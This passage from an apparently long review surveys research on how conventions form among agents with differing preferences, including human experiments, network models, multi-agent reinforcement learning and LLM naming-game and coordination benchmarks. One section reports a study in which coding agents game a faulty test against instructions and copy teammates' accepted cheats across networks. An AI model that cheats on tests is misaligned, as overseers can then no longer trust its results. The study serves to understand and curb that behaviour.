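| 3, 2 | 40% | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 4, 2 | 33% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 6, 2 | 25% | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Once the favourite is worth more than twice as much as the other option, agents in an even split are better off than if they gave way. The population as a whole still loses from the split, but there is no longer a convention that everyone would prefer to it.

A minority can end up worse off if it cares more about its preferred convention. Suppose 35% of the population prefer B, the rest prefer A, and everyone starts with their favourite. If agents get 3 for coordinating on their favourite and 2 for coordinating on the other convention, the minority is too small to keep using B, so it switches to A and gets 2. If B were worth 4 to the minority instead of 3, the minority could keep using B, but its members would average only 1.4, and the majority would average 1.95 instead of 3.

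In *Competing conventions*, Neary (2012) studied such populations using a model he called the Language Game. Each agent interacts with all the others and must use the same option in every interaction. He found that the long-run outcome depends on the groups' sizes, how strong their preferences are and how quickly they adapt, none of which affects equilibrium selection in standard models with identical agents. A group never does worse by becoming larger or quicker to adapt than the other.

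Revising choices faster can help a group get the convention it prefers. Suppose 50 agents prefer A, 50 prefer B, and all of them play B. Then 42 agents, 21 from each group, try A by mistake. A is now the better choice for those who prefer it, and B is still the better choice for the rest. If the agents that prefer A revise their choices first, 71 agents will play A, and the others will follow. If the agents that prefer B revise first, only 21 will play A, and everyone will go back to B.

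Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, tested the model on 240 students in Hong Kong. Each session had 20 participants, who played for 200 rounds without communicating. After each round, they saw how many people had chosen each option and what they themselves had earned. The researchers ran four sessions of each of three games. In the table, the majority's payoff comes first:

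| Group sizes | All on majority's favourite | All on minority's favourite | Split | Eventual convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 9 | 0.57, 0.33 | 0.43, 0.67 | 0.30, 0.28 | Minority's favourite |
| 12 and 8 | 0.58, 0.29 | 0.42, 0.71 | 0.34, 0.26 | Majority's favourite |
| 15 and 5 | 0.58, 0.20 | 0.42, 0.80 | 0.43, 0.17 | Majority's favourite |

In every game, the split was an equilibrium that gave both groups a lower payoff than the majority's convention. All four sessions of the first game began close to the split, and agents that always gave the best reply to the previous round would never have left. The students gave that reply more than 92% of the time, but every session still moved between the regions around different equilibria at least five times.

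The exceptions were systematic. When the majority's favourite was the best reply for everyone, minority members chose the other option 18% to 35% of the time, depending on the game, while majority members did so only 1% to 7% of the time. People who departed from the best reply in one round did so again in the next about half the time, while everyone else did so 3% to 4% of the time. In exit surveys, some said they had been signalling that they were unhappy with the current state.

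The 1993 theory, in which mistakes are random and equally likely for everyone, predicts the eventual convention in all three games. A version in which people deviate only towards their own favourite describes the students' behaviour better, but it predicts that the minority's favourite will always become the convention. The 1993 theory's success may be luck, since there were only three games and its predictions are for a much longer run than 200 rounds.

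### Who meets whom

So far every agent has been equally likely to meet every other. If agents mostly meet others with the same tastes, the split does less harm. With payoffs of 3 and 2, an agent that meets like-minded partners 80% of the time averages 2.4 in the split, which is better than giving way. Above 83%, the population also averages more in the split than it would under a single convention.

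A sparse network protects minorities even when agents do not seek out others with the same tastes. Suppose 35% of agents prefer B, too few to keep playing it in a fully mixed population, and every agent starts with the convention it prefers. An agent that prefers B and has four neighbours will keep playing B if at least two of them play it, which has a 44% chance of happening. An agent with 100 neighbours needs more than 40 of them to play B, and the chance of that is about 12%.

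In *Equilibria, information and frustration in heterogeneous network games with conflicting preferences*, Mazzoli and Sánchez (2017) found the same tendency in simulations of 100 agents that gave best replies to their neighbours' previous choices. The more connections the agents had, the more often they all ended up on one option. When the favourite was worth only slightly more than the alternative, everyone adopted the option that a 60% majority preferred. When it was worth almost twice as much, many of the other 40% kept to their own favourite, especially in sparse networks.

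In *Fuzzy Conventions*, Pęski (2021) asked which outcomes are possible across all large networks if each agent's taste is drawn independently and no single neighbour has much influence. In a typical equilibrium, some agents play each option. The range of possible outcomes is widest on networks made of many separate, fully connected groups, because each group can settle differently. It is narrowest on networks such as a two-dimensional grid, where a choice can spread from one neighbourhood to the next until only one overall outcome is left.

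To identify that outcome, Pęski extends risk dominance to populations with varied tastes. If the agents are ranked from most to least willing to play A, T(y) is the share of neighbours that must play A before the agent at position y will. In the selected outcome, the share of agents playing A is the x that maximises the integral of y − T(y) from 0 to x.

In the evenly divided population with payoffs of 3 and 2, T is 0.4 for the first half of the line and 0.6 for the second. The integral is 0 when everybody or nobody plays A and −0.075 when half do, so the two conventions tie and the split does worse. The split has the highest integral only if each agent's preferred convention is worth more than three times as much to it as the other.

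Pęski proves that every sufficiently large network of this kind has an equilibrium close to the selected outcome. But on most networks other equilibria may also exist, so a population could still end up in the split. His assumption that tastes are independent would fail if, for example, one company's agents shared a preference and dealt mostly with one another.

Choices are less stable when some agents want to match their neighbours and others want to differ from them. In a pair with one agent of each kind, the agent that wants to differ moves away whenever the other copies it. In *Network games with heterogeneous players*, Cao, Sánchez and Zhang (2026) analysed networks in which every agent may have its own payoffs. They proved that an equilibrium without randomisation always exists if no agent that wants to match is linked to one that wants to differ. Large, sparse random networks almost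 surely have no such equilibrium, so the agents may keep changing their choices indefinitely.

### Mismatches that learning does not remove

In the split, members of the same group all behave the same way. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2025) found that mismatches can also persist when members of the same group behave differently, provided they have different amounts of information.

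One model has two populations, such as buyers and sellers, and each agent deals only with members of the other population. New agents gradually replace old ones. Each newcomer observes a random sample of opponents and adopts the best reply to what it has seen. If everyone in a population observes the same number of opponents, and that number is more than one, almost every starting point leads to a convention. If some newcomers observe only a few opponents and others observe many, the populations may never reach a convention.

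In one example, each side values its favourite 20 times as much as the other option. Half of the newcomers observe three opponents, and the other half observe 1,000. The populations can settle into a state where 77% of each side insist on their favourite and 23% yield, so 65% of encounters end in a mismatch.

The share of agents who insist stays at 77%. Insisting is the better choice if more than one opponent in 21 yields, and 23% do. Half of the newcomers observe samples large enough to show this, so they all insist. The other half observe only three opponents and insist if at least one of them yields, which happens 54% of the time. Averaging the two halves, 77% of newcomers insist, which matches the existing share. Many newcomers with small samples wrongly yield, and the mistake persists because new ones keep arriving.

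That population could also have reached a convention from a different starting point. In another example, the favourite is worth five times as much as the other option, and half of the newcomers observe one opponent while the rest observe five. Almost every starting point then leads to persistent mismatches, with about 53% of encounters failing.

This stronger result requires the two sides to strongly prefer different outcomes. When a match is worth 3 on a side's preferred outcome and 2 on the other, the condition that Arigapudi and colleagues derive can never be met, so at least one convention remains stable whatever the mix of sample sizes. AI agents could easily differ in sample size as the model assumes, for instance if some had access to a platform's full records and others had seen only a few transactions.

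### Twenty-four learners and five colours of berry

In all these models, an agent adopts a convention simply by choosing an option. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020), agents have to discover that conventions are useful and then work to build one. The study is early and uses small neural networks, but it shows several obstacles that the simpler games leave out.

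The researchers placed 24 agents in a simulated field with 685 berry plants, divided equally among five colours. An agent received a reward of 2 for eating a ripe berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. In the standard version, four colours were each the favourite of six agents, and no agent favoured the fifth.

Berries ripened faster the more plants of the same colour there were, and the effect grew steeply. Everyone could therefore eat far more if the whole field had one colour. Agents could change the colour of unripe berries, but this took time away from eating. They could also zap one another, which removed the target from the game for 200 of the 8,000 steps in an episode.

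Each agent had its own neural network and learned only from its own rewards. It started without knowing the rules or its own tastes, and it saw only a small area around itself. The agents used model-free learning, meaning they learned which actions had paid off but did not plan ahead using a model of the world.

A field of a single colour is an equilibrium under the study's assumptions, because an agent that replants a few berries in its favourite colour slows the ripening of the rest and loses more than it gains. Köster and colleagues confirmed that agents could keep such a convention. When every berry started out yellow, agents with four different tastes learned to leave the field alone, and they ate as much as possible. But agents also left the field yellow when all 24 of them preferred red, even though they would all have been better off in a red field.

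Building a convention was harder. Even when all 24 agents preferred the same colour, they stopped increasing its share of a mixed field at about 58%. More replanting would still have helped everyone, but the agents faced a free-rider problem, since each did better by eating while others replanted. In the simple matching game, by contrast, agents can establish a convention without doing any work.

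With four equal groups, the agents often failed to start coordinating. They planted over one another's colours, zapped one another more and ate less. Köster and colleagues call this the start-up problem. Early planting is wasted unless enough others support the same colour. The researchers then varied the size of the largest group. Some populations passed a critical mass and prospered, while others remained divided. A large leading group seemed necessary for success but did not guarantee it.

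In a longer training run, the groups had 11, 5, 4 and 4 members, and the largest preferred red. Red spread to other groups even though fewer than half of the agents preferred it. At first, each group planted its own colour. Then the blue group began to plant red, and later the yellow group did too. Total planting fell as the agents stopped undoing one another's work. Runs with different random starting points gave similar results.

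A smaller group could also win if its preference was strong enough. When 16 agents preferred one colour and 8 preferred another, raising the smaller group's reward for its favourite eventually shifted the field towards that colour. A minority with strong preferences can work harder for its option in the berry field by planting more, while in the matching game it can only hold out.

In experiments by Köster and colleagues, groups of eight generally did better when every member received the same reward for their favourite colour than when rewards varied around the same average. Every member received 3 in the uniform groups, while rewards ranged from 2 to 5 in the others. The researchers had also expected a few especially keen members to help a group by acting first, but the result suggests that such members could not make up for those who cared less.

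Features unrelated to the agents' preferences could also decide the outcome. When the four groups were equal in size, making one colour brighter led the population to settle on it. Agents concentrated more on one colour when the researchers removed their ability to penalise others by zapping them.

The agents followed their conventions more out of habit than by agreement. In one version, the researchers trained 12 networks and drew 24 players from them at random for each episode, so the most common preference varied. The agents could have learned to follow the largest group in each episode, but they did not. More capable agents might, but the researchers did not test agents that can plan or talk.

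### When a few models advise everyone

In the berry field, every agent learned separately. But if many people take advice from a few language models, a single provider can change what a large part of the population does at once. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as a game among the providers. Each provider tells its clients what to do, the clients comply, and the provider tries to maximise their total payoff.

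If each provider advises only one role in an interaction, such as only buyers or only sellers, the possible equilibrium outcomes of a single round are the same as if everyone decided independently. New equilibria can appear when clients of the same provider may meet each other, because the provider then cares about the payoffs on both sides.

The split population shows what this can do. Suppose one provider advises all the agents that prefer A, another advises all those that prefer B, and each group is half of the population. With payoffs of 3 and 2, the average payoffs to the two providers' clients are:

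| | Second provider insists | Second provider yields |
|---|---|---|
| First provider insists | 1.5, 1.5 | 3, 2 |
| First provider yields | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

If both providers insist, the population is split. A single agent that gave way would lower its payoff from 1.5 to 1, but a provider that moves its whole group raises its clients' payoff from 1.5 to 2, so the split is no longer an equilibrium. The providers still disagree, because each would rather the other gave way. If they choose independently and use the same mixed strategy, each insists 80% of the time and their clients average 1.8. This is better than the split but less than the 2 that clients would get if their provider yielded to one that was sure to insist.

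If each provider's clients are instead evenly divided between the two tastes, both conventions give those clients an average of 2.5. Neither provider then prefers one convention to the other, so they face a game of pure coordination.

One provider may be able to end the split without the other's help. Suppose it advises 30% of the population, with tastes evenly divided, and tells all its clients to play B. The share playing A falls from 50% to 35%, so everyone still playing A should switch too. Even before they switch, the average payoff of the provider's clients rises from 1.5 to about 1.63. The same calculation works for any provider that advises more than a fifth of the population.

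Whether the larger of two providers does better depends on the game. In one game that Shaki and colleagues analyse, participants who choose the majority action share a prize, and the larger provider always gets more per client. In a prisoner's dilemma, the larger provider can do worse. In their example, each side loses 2 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone cooperator loses 5 and the defector loses nothing. A provider with 90% of the clients tells them to cooperate, because they mostly play against each other. The other provider tells its clients to defect. The large provider's clients lose 2.3 on average, and the small provider's clients lose 0.4.

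These results are purely theoretical. The model assumes that clients obey their provider and stay with it. When the provider with 30% of the population tells all its clients to play B, those who prefer A see their payoff drop from 1.5 to 1.3 until the rest of the population follows. They might ignore the advice or move to a provider that tells them to insist on A.

Shared advice also helps only if the provider considers its clients together. Shaki and colleagues note that developers typically optimise current models to be useful to individual users. In an evenly split population, a model that took everyone else's behaviour as given would correctly tell each user to stick with their favourite convention. Everyone would still average 1.5, even if they all used that model.

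## How groups of language models form shared conventions

Language models can settle on a common choice even when no provider directs them. Researchers usually study this with the naming game. In each interaction, two agents drawn at random from a population pick a name for the same thing without seeing each other's pick. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last few interactions, and agents get no reward for agreement across the whole population. Every name is as good as any other, so this is a pure coordination game.

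In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), 24 copies of one language model played the game. They chose among ten letters, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions and instructed it to maximise its own points. The prompt described a game with one other player and did not mention a population.

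The researchers tested Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With every model, the population came to use a single letter. All but Llama 2 did so by about round 15, where a round is a batch of interactions whose size grows with the population. Populations of 200 Llama 3 agents also reached consensus, in about as many rounds.

Some models don't need to learn a convention. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), six models had a convention by the 50th interaction, the earliest point at which the test could detect one. The full record survives for five of them, and in each of their first 20 interactions, the agents matched on the first name in the list. Flint Ashery and colleagues ruled out this shortcut by reshuffling the letters for each agent every time.

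### How unbiased agents produce a biased population

Equally good letters should win equally often, but Flint Ashery and colleagues found that some won far more often than others, even when single agents showed no preference. In a version with two letters, Q and M, agents with no history chose each about half the time. Yet groups settled on M in all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1 and 36 of 40 with Llama 2. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents settled on M in 26 of 40 runs, which is weak evidence of bias, since fair coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

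Llama 3.1's choices show where the bias comes from. Its first pick was M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. In its second interaction, it nearly always repeated its letter after a match and switched to its partner's letter after a mismatch. It did this about equally for both letters, so the overall share of M stayed close to half, at 48.7%.

The letters stopped being interchangeable in the third interaction. The table compares two histories with their mirror images, in which Q and M swap places:

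| The agent's first two interactions | Picks M | Picks Q in the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Played M against Q, then Q against M | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Matched on Q, then played Q against M | 93.6% | 84.1% |

Llama 3.1 switched away from Q more readily than from M, whereas an agent that treated the letters alike would have the same figure in both columns. Across the eight most likely histories, it picked M 56.3% of the time. That small lead is enough to tip the group toward M, because agents then see M more often, match on it more often and store those matches in memory.

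Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) extended the work to larger populations in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, then simulated agents that chose with those probabilities. Across eleven pairs of words, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where there had been none. For example, single Llama 3.1 agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more leaned towards "gay".

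Larger populations were also more predictable. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% in the smallest population shown to 100% in the largest. Above a certain size, every run that reached consensus ended on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. A developer who tests one agent, or even a few dozen, could therefore wrongly predict what thousands will do.

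Groups of language models do not always reach consensus. Large Llama populations never settled on one word from the pair "old" and "young" or the pair "less" and "more". *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reused the recorded probabilities in runs of up to 100,000 rounds and still classed some word pairs as never converging.

### How many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention

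Once a population had a convention, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter. They then looked for the critical mass, the smallest committed group that could bring everyone else over:

| Model | Population | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
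| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. In general, the letter that populations settled on more often when starting fresh was also harder to replace. Claude populations, which had the weakest bias, needed the same number of committed agents to switch in either direction.

A committed group can succeed with far less than half the population because agents remember only a few partners. Suppose each ordinary agent plays whatever most of its last five partners played. If 21% of the population is committed to the new letter, about 7% of ordinary agents will by chance have seen it from at least three of their last five partners. They switch, which makes the new letter more common, so more agents switch. In a large population of such agents, a committed group larger than about 17% of the population eventually gets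 everyone else to switch.

These thresholds depend on how long the experimenter waits. For three of the four models, the committed group had 30 rounds to succeed. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated much simpler agents, with committed agents that moved around a network. They found that in most settings even a small committed group won if given enough time. The thresholds also vary by model. In the 2026 benchmark, two models switched when 20% of agents were committed, five needed 30% or more, and two did not switch at any share tested. Two others formed no convention to overturn.

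### The dispute over training data

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may have already known what to do, since the research literature on coordination games is probably in their training data. They showed the game's description to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory. Most models recognised a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice is the best move. Fewer predicted that play would converge on one choice.

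They also argued that the simulation's code made consensus trivial. In the standard naming game, two agents that match on a name discard every other name they know, which makes later matches on that name more likely.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argued in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the models were not following a memorised script for populations. When asked, every model tested answered that it was playing against one partner. If agents had stuck rigidly to their first successful letter, as textbooks advise for two players, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would have stayed divided. The reply also cited the collective bias, the success of committed minorities and the spontaneous switches in Llama 3.1.

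Later work makes the objection about the code look weak. The simulations by Flint and colleagues have no rule for discarding names, so agents choose between both words every time, yet their populations still nearly always converge.

The objection about training data is harder to dismiss, because a model could easily have learned from that data to copy what recent partners did. Copying is enough to produce consensus in a well-mixed population and, as the calculation with five partners shows, to let a committed minority win. Neither result therefore shows that the models worked out conventions for themselves. The collective bias is better evidence for the reply, because the theory of coordination games gives no reason to favour M over Q. The favoured word also differs between models. When the options were "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o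 and Llama settled on "his".

For someone deploying agents, whether this skill carries over to real tasks matters more than where it comes from. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, point out that the experimenters supplied both the goal and the payoffs. The naming game shows that models can sustain a convention when matching earns points, but not which conventions they would form without that reward.

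### Networks and longer memories

In most real systems, agents deal with some partners much more than with others. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) placed 16 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash on each of eight networks, where every agent had three neighbours. The agents chose among ten letters and remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 interactions. The researchers ran each combination of network and memory length 18 times, for a total of 432 runs of 1,600 interactions each.

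Four of the networks, which the researchers call decentralised, had short paths between agents and little clustering. The other four, called centralised, had tighter clusters or longer paths. Agents matched their neighbours most of the time in both, but longer memories made them worse at it:

| Memory | Matches at the end, decentralised | Matches at the end, centralised | Interactions to settle, decentralised | Interactions to settle, centralised |
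|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 94.2% | 419 | 926 |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.1% | 615 | 190 |

A network has "settled" here when the number of letters in use stops changing much, even if several survive. With long memories, the centralised networks settled quickly because each cluster soon fixed on its own letter. The centralised networks consistently ended up with more letters than the decentralised ones, and longer memories increased that number in both.

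A cluster can keep its letter even though its members have no particular preference for it. Suppose two of an agent's three neighbours use J and one uses Q. The agent earns 50 points on average by playing J and nothing by playing Q, so it stays with J and the border between the clusters stays in place. Agents that linked different parts of a network matched less often than others in the same network, probably because they kept encountering different letters.

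The agents' choices fitted fictitious play, in which an agent chooses the best reply to its partners' past choices, better than a rule of repeating whatever had given the best results. This helps explain why a long memory was a disadvantage, since an agent that counts ten past choices equally is slow to notice that its neighbours have changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, when shown 240 of the recorded histories, each made the same choice as Gemini about 95% of the time. This suggests the decision rule is fairly general, although neither model played the full game.

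### Why groups that can form conventions still fail to agree

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, found much less agreement on what looks like an easier task. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents had to settle on one whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number and had no reason to care which number won. In each round, every agent sent the others a proposal and a reason for it, then voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if at least two-thirds of the agents voted to stop within 50 rounds and all of them held the same number, which had to be one of the starting numbers.

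Only 41.6% of runs succeeded, even when no agent was trying to cause trouble. The rate fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16. Most failures were timeouts. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Just warning Qwen3-14B that some agents might be malicious cut its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

These results are compatible with those from the naming game, partly because the two tasks define success differently. If each agent independently ends up on the common choice 95% of the time, two agents picked at random will match about 90% of the time in a group of any size. But the chance that everyone agrees is 81% in a group of 4 and 44% in a group of 16. If success required everyone to agree, many of the networks that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert studied would count as failures, since several letters survived even though most pairs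 matched.

The number task also required agents to recognise that they had agreed and vote to stop, whereas the naming game only required them to keep adjusting to recent partners. The models differed too, and Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B are small. The gap between them suggests that stronger models would do better. The study therefore provides little evidence about the best current models, but it does show that being able to form a convention doesn't guarantee being able to reach an explicit group decision.

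### Cheating passed on by example

Agents can also pick up a harmful practice from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed the test, so agents could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code and fail the test.

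Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams whose members could read one another's past submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

An agent that cheats passes the test whatever the others do, so this is not a convention in the sense used so far. Agents seem to copy the example partly because they take it as permission. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, although the code shown was the same. The example also shows agents a method that works. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw them cheated.

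Vaid tested how far one agent's cheating could spread in 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Submissions carried no labels. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but was 12% after three rounds when they posted warnings about the faulty test. Warnings worked less well once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate team experiment where this had happened, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

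The habit did not last when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

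### Agents that favour different conventions

In most of these experiments, the agents' preferences don't conflict. Agents in the naming game get the same reward whichever name they match on, and Berdoz and colleagues deliberately gave agents no stake in the outcome. Collective bias doesn't create a conflict either, because all the agents run the same model and are biased in the same direction.

*Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed different models in one naming game. The models favoured different names, and the group adopted the stronger model's. The paper attributes this to "assertion strength", which was measured separately for each model. If the result holds more widely, the convention in a mixed population may depend on which model has the greatest assertion strength, regardless of what the principals prefer. But the agents differed only by model, so their payoffs gave them no reason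 to hold out for the names they favoured.

Real assignments can create such reasons without stating any payoffs. Anagnou and Salge give the example of a purchasing agent that is told to "get a good deal" but also tries to help the supplier's agent. How it weighs the two aims depends on its training and the wording of its instructions, so nobody can work out the likely convention from a table of payoffs.

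A small change to the naming game would make the agents prefer different outcomes. Suppose half the agents earned 150 points for matching on Q and 100 for matching on M, and the other half earned the reverse. Both halves would still lose 50 points for a mismatch. An agent would do best by choosing its favourite if more than three-sevenths of its partners used it. If every agent knew what share of the population used each name, an evenly divided population could therefore get stuck with each half playing its favourite, as in the split population described earlier.

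With a memory of five, however, the agents would probably escape the trap. The threshold of three-sevenths lies between two-fifths and three-fifths, so an agent that chooses the best reply to its last five partners would follow the majority among them, as it would if it had no favourite. Chance majorities would then move the population towards one letter. An experiment would need longer memories or a larger gap in payoffs to test whether language models fall into the trap.

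## Simultaneous choices, shared signals and communication

Agents in the naming game could adjust to one another over many interactions, but agents that act only once and at the same time cannot. Copies of one model then easily make the same choice but struggle to take different roles, as the insist-or-yield version of Bach or Stravinsky requires.

Randomising helps only a little. If each copy insists with probability p, they take opposite roles with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most half. With payoffs of 3 and 2, copies that share a strategy can expect at most 1.25 each, slightly more than the 1.2 they would get in the mixed equilibrium.

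Larger groups are less likely to coordinate by chance. If n agents must fill n different roles and each picks one at random, the chance that they fill every role is n!/nⁿ, which is 22% for three agents and less than 4% for five. To do better, the agents need something that distinguishes them, such as an identification number, and they must all use it in the same way.

### One-shot tests on copies of a model

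*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models in about 53,000 game instances. Each agent saw the payoffs, knew that the others were running the same model, and moved once without communicating. The researchers rotated the action labels so that a habit of picking the first option would not look like coordination.

They scored each result by the players' combined payoff, a. N is the combined payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium (one where all players use the same strategy), O is the best possible combined payoff, and W is the worst possible. The score is (a − N)/(O − N) if a is at least N, and (a − N)/(N − W) otherwise, so it runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for the equilibrium. In Bach or Stravinsky with payoffs of 3 and 2, N is 2.4, O is 5 and W is 0. A pair that matches 80% of the time has a combined payoff of 4 and scores 0.62, while a pair that never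 matches scores −1.

Two of the models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, ran on their developers' servers. Both did well in two-player games. Gemini scored a perfect 1.00 in five of the seven game types. GPT scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types, including anti-coordination, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in Bach or Stravinsky, the prisoner's dilemma and the public-goods game.

The other 11 were small models that anyone can download and run. Several did well when they had to match but badly when they had to differ. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5 in anti-coordination. Gemma 4 E4B scored −0.88 in Bach or Stravinsky. With payoffs of 3 and 2, that would mean its copies matched about 6% of the time, most likely because each kept choosing its own favourite. Larger models in this group did not consistently score higher than smaller ones.

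Sinishaw and colleagues attribute these failures to the lack of a tie-breaker. However, one copy was labeled Player 1 and the other Player 2. In a simple anti-coordination game, copies that ignored these labels could not average more than 0, so GPT's score of at least 0.86 suggests that it used them. The weaker models apparently had the same labels but did not use them.

Results were much worse in games between two teams of two or three agents each. With two actions to choose from, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 E4B still scored above 0 in several types of game. With three actions, almost all scores fell below 0. Those two models scored clearly above 0 only in the threshold game, where each team needs a certain number of members to choose an action. In the team coordination game, Gemma 4 E4B's score fell from 0.13 to −0.12. The researchers did not test Gemini 3.5 Flash or GPT-5.6 Luna in teams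 because of the cost, so the drop may not apply to stronger models.

### Forks and limited capacity

The dining philosophers problem is a classic example of symmetry causing trouble in computing. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, every fork is taken and nobody can eat, a situation called deadlock.

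Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, gave the problem to groups of five agents running the same model. An episode lasted up to 30 steps and also counted as a deadlock if time ran out before everyone had eaten enough. Each figure comes from 20 or 30 episodes:

| Model | Deadlocks when all act at once | Deadlocks when they act one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
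| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random choice | 13% | 0% |

Acting in turn breaks the symmetry, because each agent can see what the previous one did. Claude and Grok still failed in some episodes with turn-taking, mainly because their agents kept waiting. When all agents acted at once, agents that chose at random had fewer deadlocks than any of the models, although the difference from GPT-5.2 could be due to chance.

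The researchers then looked for remedies, using only Gemini 2.5 Flash with all agents acting at once:

| Change | Deadlocks | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages before each move | 0% | 0.56 |
| Instruction to vary when to reach for a fork | 0% | 0.28 |
| Instruction on which fork to take first | 0% | 0.73 |

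The last instruction worked best and needed no extra messages. Even-numbered philosophers reached first for the fork on their right, and odd-numbered ones for the fork on their left. Some neighbours therefore reached for the same fork, so one of them got nothing and another fork stayed free. Asking agents to think about what the others would do also cut deadlocks to 5%, but letting them remember earlier steps made no detectable difference.

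Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the rules around the agents, rather than the model's ability, determine the outcome. The second table supports the claim about rules for one model. The first table gives some reason to doubt that ability is unimportant, since rates under identical rules ranged from 25% to 90%.

Agents that compete for limited capacity also need to take different roles, because some must hold back. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to request one unit of a shared resource. In the main comparison, four agents shared two units. If each agent decided by coin toss, three or more would request a unit and overload the system in 31.25% of rounds. Groups of smaller language models caused overloads in 53.8% of rounds, and groups of larger models in 72.5%.

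Mori and Johnson suggest that similar reasoning led the agents to make requests at the same time. Correlated choices do make total demand vary more. But if at least three agents make requests in 72.5% of rounds, the average is at least about 2.2 requests per round. The system had only two units, so the agents must also have made requests too often.

The scoring rule encouraged them to. An agent gained a point if it made a request and demand stayed within capacity, or if it held back and demand exceeded capacity, and it lost a point otherwise. An agent that held back when exactly two others made requests therefore lost a point, even though it had prevented an overload. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium of a single round, each agent makes a request 65% of the time, and overloads occur 57% of the time. The smaller models were close to that figure. Coin tossing is a reasonable benchmark for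 safety, but the agents were told to maximise their own points.

Mori and Johnson caution that prompts and other settings may have differed between the larger and smaller models, so size may not explain the gap. Prompt wording clearly mattered. When three agents running larger models shared one unit, overloads occurred in 25% of rounds if all three were told to be cautious and in 89% if all three were told to be optimistic.

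### Agreeing on who gets what

Agents can turn the problem of choosing different roles into one of choosing the same answer if each says who should take a given role. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* with two to six simulated robots on a grid, each of which had to reach a different goal. The robots ranked the goals and exchanged rankings once. When several wanted the same goal, each robot's copy of the language model separately named the robot that should get it.

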